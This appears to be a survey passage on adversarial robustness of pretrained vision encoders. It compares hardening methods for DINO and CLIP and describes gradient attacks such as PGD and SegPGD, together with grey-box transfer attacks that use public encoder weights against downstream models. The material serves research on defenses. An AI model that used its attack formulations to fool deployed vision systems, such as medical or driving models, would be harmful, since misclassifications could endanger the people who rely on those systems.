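Adversarial fine-tuning is slow because it generates attacks during training, and freezing the encoder doesn't remove that step. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed a Swin model on Caltech-256. Full fine-tuning took 2.3 hours on clean images and 13.5 hours with seven-step PGD. Training only the head took 0.7 hours on clean images and 12.0 hours with the same attack.

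The obvious way to save time is to train with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. This often causes *catastrophic overfitting* in models trained from scratch, where the model learns to resist the single large step but suddenly loses almost all its robustness to attacks with several smaller steps. Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch this way at 8/255, and it ended with almost no robust accuracy under PGD.

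Fine-tuning from a robust encoder was much more stable. With full fine-tuning, the problem was absent at 8/255 but began at 12/255. With a frozen encoder, it didn't appear even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that limiting how much the features change keeps the model away from the bad solution. They also found that the one-step and seven-step perturbations were quite similar at small budgets.

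Across five datasets and four ways of adapting the Swin encoder, one-step training lowered average robust accuracy by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, but took about a quarter of the time. AutoAttack results on two of the datasets showed similarly small drops, so the models' robustness to PGD wasn't just due to gradient masking.

Zhao and Bagchi then applied robust linear initialization to Stanford Dogs, using either attack in each of the two steps. It raised robust accuracy by an average of 23.64 points at 4/255 and 11.70 points at 8/255 compared with full fine-tuning from a random head.

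| Attack used for the head, then for full fine-tuning | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Time at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step, seven-step | 64.64% | 36.56% | 749 minutes |
| Seven-step, one-step | 64.63% | 35.47% | 465 minutes |
| One-step, seven-step | 65.73% | 37.35% | 465 minutes |
| One-step, one-step | 64.56% | 35.34% | 182 minutes |

Using the slower attack in both stages gained only 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255 over the one-step attack throughout. It took 4.1 times as long by the table's figures, or 4.2 times according to the paper's text. The mixed version in the third row did better at both budgets than the version with the slower attack in both stages, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise.

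The large gains over full fine-tuning need the same caution as before, because full fine-tuning with a random head was a weak baseline on this dataset. At 4/255, training only the head gave about 69%, higher than any version of robust linear initialization in the table. At 8/255, updating only the constants in each layer gave 37.2%, about the same as the best version.

Results can also differ a lot between laboratories. Hua and colleagues and Zhao and Bagchi each took a robust Swin encoder from the same public collection, trained only a head on Stanford Dogs with seven-step PGD at 8/255, and tested it with ten-step PGD. Hua and colleagues measured 45.5%, while Zhao and Bagchi measured 34.2%. This 11-point gap is larger than most differences between methods in either paper.

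### A benchmark of 1,440 configurations

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* combines 40 pre-trained encoders with two losses (classic and TRADES) and three ways of adapting them: full fine-tuning for 50 passes through the data, full fine-tuning for 5 passes, and training only the head for 50 passes. Repeating this on six datasets gives 1,440 configurations. The datasets contain photographs of aircraft, cars, flowers, pets and everyday objects, and satellite images of land use.

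All training used a ten-step attack at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each model was then tested on clean images, common corruptions such as blur, and adversarial attacks in three norms. These five tests produced 7,200 measurements across all models. The adversarial tests appear to rotate through the parts of AutoAttack, using one per image. If so, the scores are higher than those from a full AutoAttack test, which can use every part against each image.

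The main ranking uses *Borda scores*, which give each configuration points for how many others it beats on each dataset and test. After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, an ordinary ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ranked first with the TRADES loss. It had been pre-trained with labels on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. The best robust encoder ranked ninth. Robust encoders took the top three places both after 5 passes and when only the head was trained.

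The paper concludes that robust pre-training is the clear winner when resources are limited. That conclusion is weaker than the rankings suggest, because accuracy was so low in the two limited settings. Summed over all 30 combinations of dataset and test, the best configuration's accuracy was 19.8 out of 30 after 50 passes, 7.7 after 5 passes and 9.1 with a trained head alone. The last two scores are average accuracies of only 26% and 30%.

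The 5-pass setting involves very little training. The batch size was 1,042 and the flower dataset has 1,020 training images, so each pass updated the weights only once. Five updates are hardly enough to train a randomly initialized head. Even on the car dataset, the largest of the six, 5 passes give only about 35 updates.

Borda scores can also be misleading when most models fail. With only the head trained, a small ordinary network placed tenth with a total of 0.54 out of 30, while random guessing would score about 0.55. A model that gives the same answer to every image can't be fooled, so it may rank above a useful classifier whose accuracy under attack is zero. When the models in this setting are ranked by total accuracy instead, only one of the top three has a robust encoder.

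Zhao and Bagchi's measurements showed that training only the head doesn't save much time either. A team that has time for 50 passes with a frozen encoder probably has time to train the whole model.

### Matched encoders

The winning ConvNeXt was pre-trained on more data than the benchmark's five robust encoders, which all used the smaller ImageNet-1k. The benchmark therefore shows which available encoder works best, but not what robust pre-training would achieve with equal data. A fairer comparison uses ordinary and robust encoders with the same architecture, all pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives total accuracy out of 30 after 50 passes.

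| Architecture | TRADES, robust encoder | TRADES, ordinary encoder | Classic loss, robust encoder | Classic loss, ordinary encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base | 16.6 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 14.7 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 14.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| DeiT, small | 13.2 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| ViT, base | 9.3 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 11.3 |

The robust and ordinary encoders each did better in five of the ten comparisons. Robust pre-training therefore had no general advantage here, although it helped a lot for DeiT, a small vision transformer. The totals include results on clean and corrupted images, where ordinary encoders may have an advantage, so they don't isolate adversarial robustness.

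The choice of loss mattered more consistently among the best configurations, and the ten ranked highest after 50 passes all used TRADES. The winning encoder's total was 19.8 with TRADES and 16.0 with the classic loss. The benchmark fixed TRADES's β at 1 because the classic loss has no equivalent setting to tune, so TRADES might do even better with a different value.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends switching losses between pre-training and fine-tuning. In five of the six datasets, the best configuration with a robust encoder used a different loss for fine-tuning than for pre-training. But all the robust encoders were pre-trained with the classic loss, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which did better overall anyway. The paper gives a p-value of 0.041 for the result, while the probability of at least five heads in six fair coin tosses is 0.11.

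### Starting from an ordinary encoder

Most public encoders are not robust, so a team may not find a robust version of the one it wants. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) studied full adversarial fine-tuning of six non-robust encoders. Training often failed with the usual fixed perturbation budget. At a budget of 4/255, a CLIP ConvNeXt reached only 2.8% clean accuracy when classifying car models and 3.1% when classifying aircraft types.

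The failures seem to come from a slow start. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first pass through the training data. With adversarial training at 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about pass 10 on Caltech-256, pass 25 on cars and pass 30 on aircraft. Datasets with longer delays also lost more final accuracy. The attacks appear to disrupt the encoder's useful features before the head has learned to use them.

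Ngnawé and colleagues therefore start with a budget of zero, which is the same as ordinary fine-tuning, and later raise it steadily to the target. They call this *epsilon scheduling*. The table shows some of their results at 4/255, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Ordinary encoder and dataset | Fixed budget | Scheduled budget |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.8% / 1.6% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
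| CLIP ConvNeXt, aircraft | 3.1% / 2.5% | 81.7% / 50.7% |
| CLIP ViT, Caltech-256 | 31.9% / 15.5% | 74.8% / 46.6% |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
| ConvNeXt, dogs | 68.9% / 31.6% | 78.4% / 26.3% |

At this budget, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of encoder and dataset. It raised robust accuracy in 21 of them and lowered it in 9, and the losses were mostly in cases where the fixed budget had already worked fairly well. The schedule is therefore effective when training with the fixed budget fails, but it can reduce robustness somewhat in other cases.

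The paper also averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, and the schedule did better on this measure in every case at 4/255. The average is useful if the strength of future attacks is unknown. However, it includes clean accuracy, and an attacker who can use the full budget has no reason to use less.

These experiments show that an ordinary encoder can be a much better starting point than failed runs suggest. They don't show that it matches a robust encoder, because the main comparison includes only ordinary ones. The experiments also share a researcher, Heuillet, with the large benchmark, so they aren't fully independent support for its conclusions.

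### Why the results disagree

Hua and colleagues say an adversarially robust encoder is necessary, while *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that ordinary encoders performed best after long training. The perturbation budget could explain much of this disagreement, since Hua and colleagues trained at 8/255 and the *Guide* at 4/255. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ConvNeXt on bird species with a fixed budget, robust accuracy was 47.1% at 4/255 and 2.3% at 8/255. Clean accuracy also fell, from 76.3% to 5.0%, so the model had barely learned the task at the larger budget.

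The encoders also differed. Hua and colleagues tested only transformers, while the benchmark's winner was convolutional. A CLIP vision transformer did badly in their tests. In the benchmark, a CLIP ConvNeXt came fourth and the corresponding CLIP vision transformer came 30th.

Training details may also have favoured the ordinary encoders. The benchmark tuned separate learning rates for the encoder and the head, which could limit the damage from a random head. TRADES includes a loss on clean images from the start, so it may help the model learn the task early, much as epsilon scheduling does. Neither study tested these explanations directly. The benchmark also gave each configuration 140 minutes of compute for tuning, so large encoders got fewer attempts to find good settings.

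The TWINS and AutoLoRa papers agree with Hua and colleagues. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, the TWINS paper calls robust pre-training "indispensable to downstream robustness" and doesn't apply the method to ordinary encoders, while AutoLoRa performed worst when it started from one. Both papers came before epsilon scheduling, so they don't show how well an ordinary encoder would do with it.

If the hospital plans to train only a small part of the model or needs to resist attacks at 8/255, a robust encoder is the safer choice. If it can train the whole model at 4/255, it should also try a strong ordinary encoder with TRADES or a scheduled budget. The children's X-ray collection has 7,728 training images, about as many as the benchmark's largest dataset, but none of these experiments used medical images. The benchmark's encoders have at most about 90 million parameters, while the largest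 DINOv3 has 7 billion. The benchmark also tested only classification, so the road team can't assume that the same encoders would work best for labelling every pixel of a street scene.

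## One encoder tested on several tasks

The developer of a public encoder doesn't know whether other teams will use it to classify X-rays, label road scenes or estimate distances. Making the encoder robust once could, in principle, protect all of these systems. To test this, researchers must keep the encoder fixed and change the task. Kowalczuk and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier work on self-supervised encoders had tested robustness only for classification with linear heads. In their tests, which also covered segmentation and depth estimation, a hardened encoder resisted embedding attacks fairly well but failed against task attacks almost everywhere.

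### Hardening an encoder before choosing a task

The hardened encoder was a mid-sized vision transformer from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and returns one feature vector for each patch, plus one that summarises the whole image. Kowalczuk and colleagues left out SimCLR and a similar encoder, SimSiam, because they did too badly at segmentation and depth estimation even without an attack.

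They hardened the encoder with DeACL, the usual short name for DecoupledACL. This method copies a finished encoder and trains the copy with the loss

L = d( g_R(x), g(x) ) + γ · d( g_R(x_adv), g_R(x) )

where g is the frozen original, g_R is the copy, x_adv is an attacked version of the image, and d measures how much two feature vectors differ in direction. The first term preserves the original features. The second keeps them steady under attack, and γ, set to 2, gives this more weight. (The paper defines d as cosine similarity, but minimising the loss would then push the vectors apart, so d is presumably the negative of it.)

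The loss needs no labels or head, so a developer can use it before anyone has chosen a downstream task. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained the copy for 100 passes over ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They then froze the original encoder and the hardened copy, and used clean images to train a linear head on each for every task.

### Attacking segmentation and depth estimation

In segmentation, a plain PGD attack on the total loss can waste effort, because it can keep raising the loss on pixels that the model already labels wrongly. SegPGD, a 2022 attack by Gu and colleagues, weights the two groups of pixels differently:

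L = ((1 − λ)/N) · Σ L_j over correct pixels + (λ/N) · Σ L_k over wrong pixels

N is the number of pixels. The weight λ starts at zero and grows with each step, so the attack first concentrates on pixels the model still classifies correctly. Later it weights correct and misclassified pixels about equally, which helps keep the misclassified ones from becoming correct again.

Suppose the attacker can either raise the loss of a wrong pixel from 3 to 6 or raise the loss of a correct pixel from 0.5 to 1.5. The second change lowers the probability of the correct label from 61% to 22%, which may well change the predicted label. Plain PGD makes the first change because it adds 3 to the total loss, while the second adds only 1. With λ at 0.2, SegPGD multiplies these gains by 0.2 and 0.8, giving 0.6 and 0.8, so it makes the second change.

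In depth estimation, the model predicts how far each pixel is from the camera. Let r_i be the logarithm of the predicted distance minus the logarithm of the true one. The main part of the loss that the attack maximises is

L_pixel = √( (1/N) Σ r_i² − (0.85/N²) (Σ r_i)² )

(The paper omits the square on the second sum, probably by mistake.) This loss is 0.27 if an attack doubles every predicted distance, and 0.69 if it doubles half of them and halves the rest. The attack therefore raises the loss more by distorting the shape of a scene than by moving the whole scene nearer or further. A smaller second term penalises wrong differences in depth between neighbouring pixels.

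The results use a different measure, the root-mean-square error of the predicted distances, so an attack that maximised this error directly might do more damage. A car also needs the actual distance to a pedestrian, so doubling every predicted distance would be dangerous even though the resulting loss would be fairly small.

The table gives results for the original and hardened DINO encoders. Every attack used 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. Segmentation scores measure overlap from 0 to 1, and lower numbers are better for depth.

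| Task and dataset | Encoder | No attack | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | original | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| | hardened | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | original | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| | hardened | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| Classification, STL-10 | original | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| | hardened | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | original | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
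| | hardened | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | original | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| | hardened | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth | original | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| | hardened | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

On Cityscapes, the hardened encoder lost a fifth of its clean score, and the task attack still reduced the segmentation score almost to zero. The score under the embedding attack was 0.31, so someone who ran only that attack might have thought the model was nearly safe. Hardening reduced the depth error under the task attack by less than 5%.

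Better clean performance didn't make an encoder more robust either. The larger of two DINOv2 encoders had the lowest depth error without an attack (0.46) but the highest under the task attack (2.74).

### Why stable features did not protect the tasks

According to Nern and colleagues' second theorem, a linear head's answer cannot change if the features move less than a certain limit. The task attack fooled the hardened model on almost every CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker with this budget can move the features past the limit for nearly all of these images. The embedding attack, which ignores the head, mostly did not move the features in harmful directions.

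DeACL does not train for the limit on how far an image's features can move before the answer changes, because that limit depends on a head that has not been trained yet. Its loss can therefore be close to its minimum for an image that is easy to attack. Suppose an image's feature vector has length 1 and is 0.2 away from the boundary with a wrong answer. If an attack turns the vector so that its tip moves 0.25 straight towards the boundary, the answer changes. The old and new vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the attack barely changes the second term of the loss.

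The training attack may have been another weakness. According to Kowalczuk and colleagues, DeACL makes its adversarial examples on the original encoder. If so, the copy never trained against attacks aimed at its own weak points.

Kowalczuk and colleagues instead suggest a mismatch between the training and test data. They pre-trained and hardened their encoder on ImageNet, while DeACL's developers, who reported good robustness against task attacks, pre-trained, hardened and tested theirs on CIFAR-10. The STL-10 result supports this explanation. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, but its pictures come from ImageNet, and it was the only classification dataset where the hardened model's accuracy stayed clearly above random under the task attack.

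Even there, the model misclassified more than three-quarters of the images. The attack budget was also twice the 4/255 used for hardening. A test at 4/255 would have shown how much of the failure came from this difference, but the paper doesn't report one.

Longer training is unlikely to solve the problem. Robustness to embedding attacks rose noticeably in the first ten passes and then levelled off, while robustness to task attacks hardly changed on any dataset except STL-10. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest also hardening the encoder against attacks on each intended task. That could help with the chosen tasks, but a developer would have to guess them in advance, which DeACL was meant to make unnecessary.

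### Eight encoders on three kinds of task

Some encoders may also be somewhat more robust than others without any hardening. A team could choose one for that reason if the advantage carries over to the team's task. Çağatan and colleagues tested this with seven self-supervised encoders and one trained on labels, all with the ResNet-50 architecture.

They froze each encoder and trained three kinds of model on it: a linear head for each of nine image collections; DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network with several layers of its own, on Pascal VOC; and Faster R-CNN, which draws boxes around objects, to find people in the INRIA Person photographs. Each cell in the table gives the relative drop and, in brackets, the score without an attack and the average score under attack.

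| Encoder | Classification | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 51% (80.5 → 40.3) | 74% (76.2 → 19.9) | 79% (87.3 → 18.5) |
| Barlow Twins | 54% (80.3 → 37.8) | 73% (76.9 → 20.5) | 75% (88.4 → 21.9) |
| VICReg | 54% (79.9 → 37.7) | 74% (77.9 → 20.5) | 84% (88.4 → 14.0) |
| BYOL | 55% (78.7 → 36.6) | 75% (76.7 → 19.0) | 80% (87.4 → 17.3) |
| DINO | 57% (80.7 → 35.6) | 76% (77.0 → 18.9) | 75% (87.6 → 22.0) |
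| SimCLR | 57% (73.1 → 33.0) | 74% (75.6 → 19.3) | 85% (87.7 → 13.1) |
| SwAV | 60% (79.2 → 32.4) | 75% (76.5 → 19.2) | 76% (86.6 → 20.5) |
| Trained on labels | 60% (74.6 → 31.2) | 78% (74.2 → 16.5) | 79% (86.1 → 18.0) |

The classification drops appear to be averages of nine separate percentages, so they don't exactly match the scores beside them. Each kind of task was tested with its own set of attacks, so the drops don't show that detection is more fragile than classification.

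Vulnerability on ImageNet correlated strongly with vulnerability on the other classification datasets (0.94 between the relative drops), but this link did not extend to the other tasks. In segmentation, all eight encoders lost about three-quarters of their score. In detection, the encoders' ranking changed, and VICReg went from one of the smallest drops to one of the largest.

Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the segmentation attacks mainly exploit the segmentation network, not the encoder. The earlier Cityscapes results make this doubtful as a general explanation, because SegPGD reduced the score to 0.06 or less with every encoder even though the head was a single linear layer with little in it to exploit.

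The choice of attacks may explain some of the similarity. The segmentation average covers seven attacks, including two that can't separate stronger encoders from weaker ones. DAG left every encoder with a score below 0.1 out of 100, and Asma left them all between 70 and 77, close to their clean scores. Under PGD, the scores ranged from 10.5 for the encoder trained on labels to 14.1 for Barlow Twins, which is a third higher, but both models are practically useless at that level.

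A single attack can also change how encoders rank in detection. Çağatan and colleagues report that Barlow Twins scored 44.9 and VICReg 10.3 under BIM, which repeats the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. That difference accounts for more than three-fifths of the gap between their average scores. All eight models stayed above 74 under PGD but fell below 10 under a plain gradient method, so the PGD settings were probably poor. On COCO, a larger and more varied detection dataset, the relative drops in score ranged from 50% to 67%, and the encoder trained on labels did worst.

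Fine-tuning the encoder instead of freezing it did not make segmentation more robust. With fine-tuning, DINO's Pascal VOC score fell from 77.0 to 71.7 without an attack and from 18.8 to 16.4 under attack.

For classification, the effect of training the whole model depended on the type of attack. The rank correlation between an encoder's drop on ImageNet and its drop after fine-tuning was only 0.12 for attacks made for individual images, but 0.88 for universal perturbations, where one pattern has to work on many images. The choice of pre-training therefore seems to have a more lasting effect on resistance to universal perturbations. With only eight encoders, the 0.12 is very uncertain, but the 0.88 is harder to attribute to chance.

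### Why DINO scores 35.6% in one study and 0% in another

In the tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues, an ordinary DINO encoder with a linear head had 0% accuracy under attack on three datasets. Here DINO keeps 35.6%. The difference is mostly because 35.6% is an average over nine datasets and 34 attacks, some of them very weak. The table shows a few of DINO's CIFAR-10 results from Çağatan and colleagues, with budgets presumably in units of 1/255.

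| Attack on DINO, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.9% |
| Change to one pixel | 88.4% |
| Single-step attack, budget 0.25 | 27.6% |
| Single-step attack, budget 1 | 52.6% |
| 40-step PGD, budget 0.25 | 20.9% |
| 40-step PGD, budget 1 | 0.0% |
| Average of all 34 attacks | 27.0% |

The single-step attack did less damage with the larger budget, probably because one big step can overshoot the harmful region. The average still includes this result.

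Under PGD with a budget of 1, DINO's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, 1.8% on Caltech-101 and 2.8% on a set of texture photographs. If the unit is 1/255, this budget is an eighth of the one Kowalczuk and colleagues used. In both studies, a linear model on DINO had almost no robustness against a strong attack.

The encoders also differed, but this doesn't explain why the 35.6% from a ResNet-50 is higher than the 0% from a vision transformer. When Çağatan and colleagues tested a larger DINO transformer on ImageNet under the same PGD attack, it was more robust than the ResNet-50, keeping 8.4% compared with 0.1%.

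### CLIP and zero-shot classification

So far, each team has had to train a head. CLIP makes even that unnecessary. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and its developers trained them together on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". The model chooses the class with the highest score

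score_k = cos( g(x), t_k )

where t_k is the text vector for class k. The text vectors do the job of the head's weight matrix W, and a new task only needs new sentences. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification. Since no downstream training takes place, the image encoder is the obvious place to add robustness.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a mid-sized CLIP transformer on 14 datasets that include everyday objects, scenes, aircraft, textures and satellite images. The model's average accuracy was 62.0% on clean images and 0.05% under AutoAttack at 1/255.

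### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) hardens CLIP through ordinary adversarial training on labeled ImageNet images, with the text vectors for the ImageNet classes as a fixed head. The robustness is meant to carry over to classes outside ImageNet.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, uses no labels. It keeps the features of an attacked image close to those that the original CLIP gives to the clean image:

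min_θ E( max_δ ‖ g_θ(x + δ) − g₀(x) ‖² )

Here g₀ is the original image encoder and g_θ is the one in training. The perturbation budget includes zero, so the formula keeps both clean and perturbed features close to the original ones. DeACL needs a separate term for each. The target features stay fixed during training, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by giving every image the same vector.

Xing and colleagues retrained both methods on ImageNet and compared them with two later variants of TeCoA and with their own method, AdvFLYP. They trained with a budget of 1/255. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

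| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |

FARE lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, compared with 10.7 for TeCoA, but it was clearly less robust. It still kept 21% accuracy under a task attack at 1/255, although it was trained only to limit how far its features move. Stable features can therefore protect a model when the attacker's budget is small. At 4/255, four times its training budget, FARE kept almost no accuracy. This makes it more likely that DeACL failed partly because it was attacked at twice its training budget.

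FARE's figures warrant some caution. Xing and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and ended training when robustness on a small labelled dataset stopped improving. That rule may suit methods trained on labels better than FARE, which is designed to preserve features.

TGA-ZSR, which also trains CLIP to focus its attention on the parts of an image that match the correct label, kept 37.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking is a likely explanation, though the rerun may have been faulty. Xing and colleagues also average the results of three attacks, which ranks TGA-ZSR (25.4%) above FARE (22.1%), even though FARE keeps 21% accuracy under AutoAttack.

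### Hardening CLIP with captions

AdvFLYP trains CLIP on adversarial pictures in the way CLIP was originally trained, by matching pictures to their captions. Xing and colleagues used a million captioned pictures from the web, in batches of 256. The attack perturbs all the pictures in a batch together so that they match their own captions less well than the captions of other pictures. Training then updates the image encoder to restore the correct matches, while the text encoder stays frozen. Training the text encoder too lowered robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%.

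They also added two penalties. One compares the attacked features with the clean features and with those of the original CLIP. The other makes the same comparisons for the probabilities the model assigns to the captions.

| Penalties | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| On features | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| On probabilities | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| On both | 55.8% | 37.7% |

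The penalty on features improved clean accuracy by 3.2 points but barely changed robust accuracy. The penalty on probabilities, which are closer to what the model uses to choose an answer, raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points.

Xing and colleagues also measured how far an attack turned the feature vectors of 256 ImageNet pictures. The average angle was about 34 degrees for the original CLIP and less than 6 degrees (a cosine similarity above 0.99) for AdvFLYP with both penalties. Yet ten-step PGD still reduced that model's ImageNet accuracy from 52.4% to 31.2%. Small movements can change many answers, probably because the vectors of many pictures lie close to the boundary between two classes.

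The paper attributes AdvFLYP's success to both the web data and the training goal. Its own experiments suggest that the captions mattered most:

- With both penalties, TeCoA kept 33.9% under AutoAttack.
- With CLIP's original matching loss but only class names as text, and the penalty on probabilities, training on ImageNet gave 33.3%.
- With the same loss, both penalties and a full description of each ImageNet picture written by another AI model, it gave 36.9%.
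- With captioned pictures from the web, it gave 37.7%.

Changing the loss alone did not help, and replacing ImageNet with web pictures added less than a point. Most of the gain came when full descriptions replaced class names. A description may mention the background, colours and other objects, so the encoder has to keep more of the picture's content stable than it would need to recognise a class.

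Training on ImageNet labels gave more robustness on ImageNet itself. PMG-AFT, which is TeCoA with the penalty on probabilities, kept 39.4% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, compared with 31.2% for AdvFLYP. On four other datasets with many of the same classes, including sketches and artistic renderings, AdvFLYP was ahead by one point on average. DeACL also did best on images like those used to harden it.

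Results vary widely across the 14 datasets behind the averages. Under AutoAttack, AdvFLYP with both penalties had 78.5% accuracy on STL-10, 5.7% on aircraft types and 11.5% on satellite images, where there are ten classes and guessing would score about 10%. Clean accuracy on the satellite images also fell, from 38.3% with the original CLIP to 24.4%. This gives hospitals reason to be cautious about using such a model on X-rays, which also look very different from most pictures on the web.

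Increasing the training set from 100,000 captioned pictures to a million raised robust accuracy from 31.8% to 37.7% and clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8%. With 100,000 pictures, a version of the transformer that divides the image into smaller patches reached 33.6% robust accuracy and 56.1% clean accuracy. Even a million pictures is only 0.25% of what CLIP's developers used for pre-training, so we can learn little from these experiments about what adversarial training at full scale could achieve.

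### Hardened encoders in vision-language models

Many models that answer questions about images combine an image encoder, such as CLIP's, with a language model. Developers train the language model to work with that encoder's features. If a hardened encoder replaces the original and produces different features for clean images, the language model receives input unlike what it was trained on, and its answers may get worse.

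Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE for this situation. FARE trains the clean features to stay close to the original ones, so a team can replace the original CLIP encoder with the hardened one without changing the language model. TeCoA trains the encoder only to separate the ImageNet classes, so the encoder can lose details needed to answer questions about an image. Xing and colleagues measured a smaller loss of clean accuracy for FARE, which fits this reasoning, although they tested only classification.

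Robustness is harder to predict. An attacker with access to the complete model can run a task attack on the language model's answer, and FARE did poorly against task attacks on CLIP at budgets above 1/255. Many vision-language models also use the features of every patch, while CLIP classifies an image from a single vector. A method that stabilizes that vector may leave the patch features easier to change. Hardening gave almost no protection against task attacks on the segmentation and depth heads on DINO, which also used patch features.

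Hardening the encoder of a model such as PaliGemma the way FARE does could avoid retraining the whole model, but only if the new encoder's features for clean images stay close enough to the original encoder's for the language model to use. Developers would need to check the model's answers on clean images and then attack the complete model.

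## Attacks built from the public encoder alone

Several research groups have simulated an attacker who has the public encoder but not the model that a downstream team built from it. When the downstream team freezes an ordinary encoder, attacks built from the encoder alone often work almost as well as attacks built from the complete model.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the finished model, including its weights, and can run PGD on it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model and can only send it inputs and observe its answers. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* studies the cases in between, which it calls grey-box. In these, the attacker knows the public encoder and perhaps the downstream dataset, the number of layers in the head, or whether the team trained the whole model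 or only the head.

This attacker can run an embedding attack on the encoder or build a *proxy*. A proxy is the attacker's own downstream model, built from the same encoder and trained on the attacker's guess at the real task. The attacker runs a task attack on the proxy and tries the resulting images on the real target.

The *transfer success rate* measures how well this works:

TSR = (adversarial images that the target misclassifies) / (all adversarial images tested)

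The numerator of the transfer success rate includes images that the target would have misclassified anyway. If a model has 80% clean accuracy, even an attack that has no effect has a success rate of about 20%. A rate of 50% on that model means the attack lowered accuracy by 30 points, so the rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

### Attacks on 352 adapted models

The paper's experiments used 21 public encoders, with pre-training methods from 2016 to 2021. Each encoder was adapted to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and photographs of pet breeds. The four tuning methods used on each dataset trained either the whole model or only the head, with one or three layers in the head.

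That makes 336 models. The paper's total is 352, and the other 16 are probably a second set trained from one encoder for a separate test. The researchers used every model as a target, with the other models from the same encoder as proxies. This gives about 5,000 pairs, so the paper's roughly 20,000 comparisons presumably include several attacks on each pair.

The table shows average transfer success rates for seven of the encoders.

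| Encoder and pre-training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, colorization | 89.9% | 98.1% | 24.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-50, rotation prediction | 47.7% | 72.6% | 37.9% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-50, NPID | 58.4% | 80.4% | 49.8% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 51.6% | 65.9% | 30.3% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 50.2% | 67.9% | 27.7% | 45.3% |
| DeiT-Small, DINO | 63.4% | 85.1% | 26.6% | 47.3% |
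| XCiT-Small, DINO | 49.5% | 64.8% | 27.2% | 46.8% |

The results table doesn't include clean accuracies, which makes the highest figures doubtful. All five encoders trained by colorization (predicting the colours of a greyscale picture) had rates of 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time. The attacks may have reduced these models to guessing, or the models may have been poor to begin with.

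The averages also hide large differences between tuning methods. Proxy attacks came close to white-box attacks when the target's team had trained only the head, but were much weaker when the team had trained every weight. Not knowing which of these the team had done weakened the attack most, followed by not knowing the dataset. The number of layers in the head hardly mattered.

The embedding attack did better than almost all the proxy attacks. It also beat Square Attack, the paper's black-box baseline, but the comparison was very uneven because the researchers allowed Square Attack only 10 queries per image. AutoAttack allows it up to 5,000, and the researchers note that black-box methods typically need between 1,000 and 100,000.

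### Are the weights worth as much as everything else?

The paper claims that having the encoder's weights is as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about the target. To test this, the researchers trained a set of target models and a set of closely matched proxies from one SwAV encoder, using the same data and tuning methods but different batch sizes. On average, the embedding attack did at least as well as attacks built from the proxies.

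This comparison doesn't test the claim, because the proxies also started from the public SwAV encoder, so the attacker who supposedly knew everything except the weights had the encoder's weights too. The experiment compares an attacker who has only the encoder with one who has the encoder and the full training recipe.

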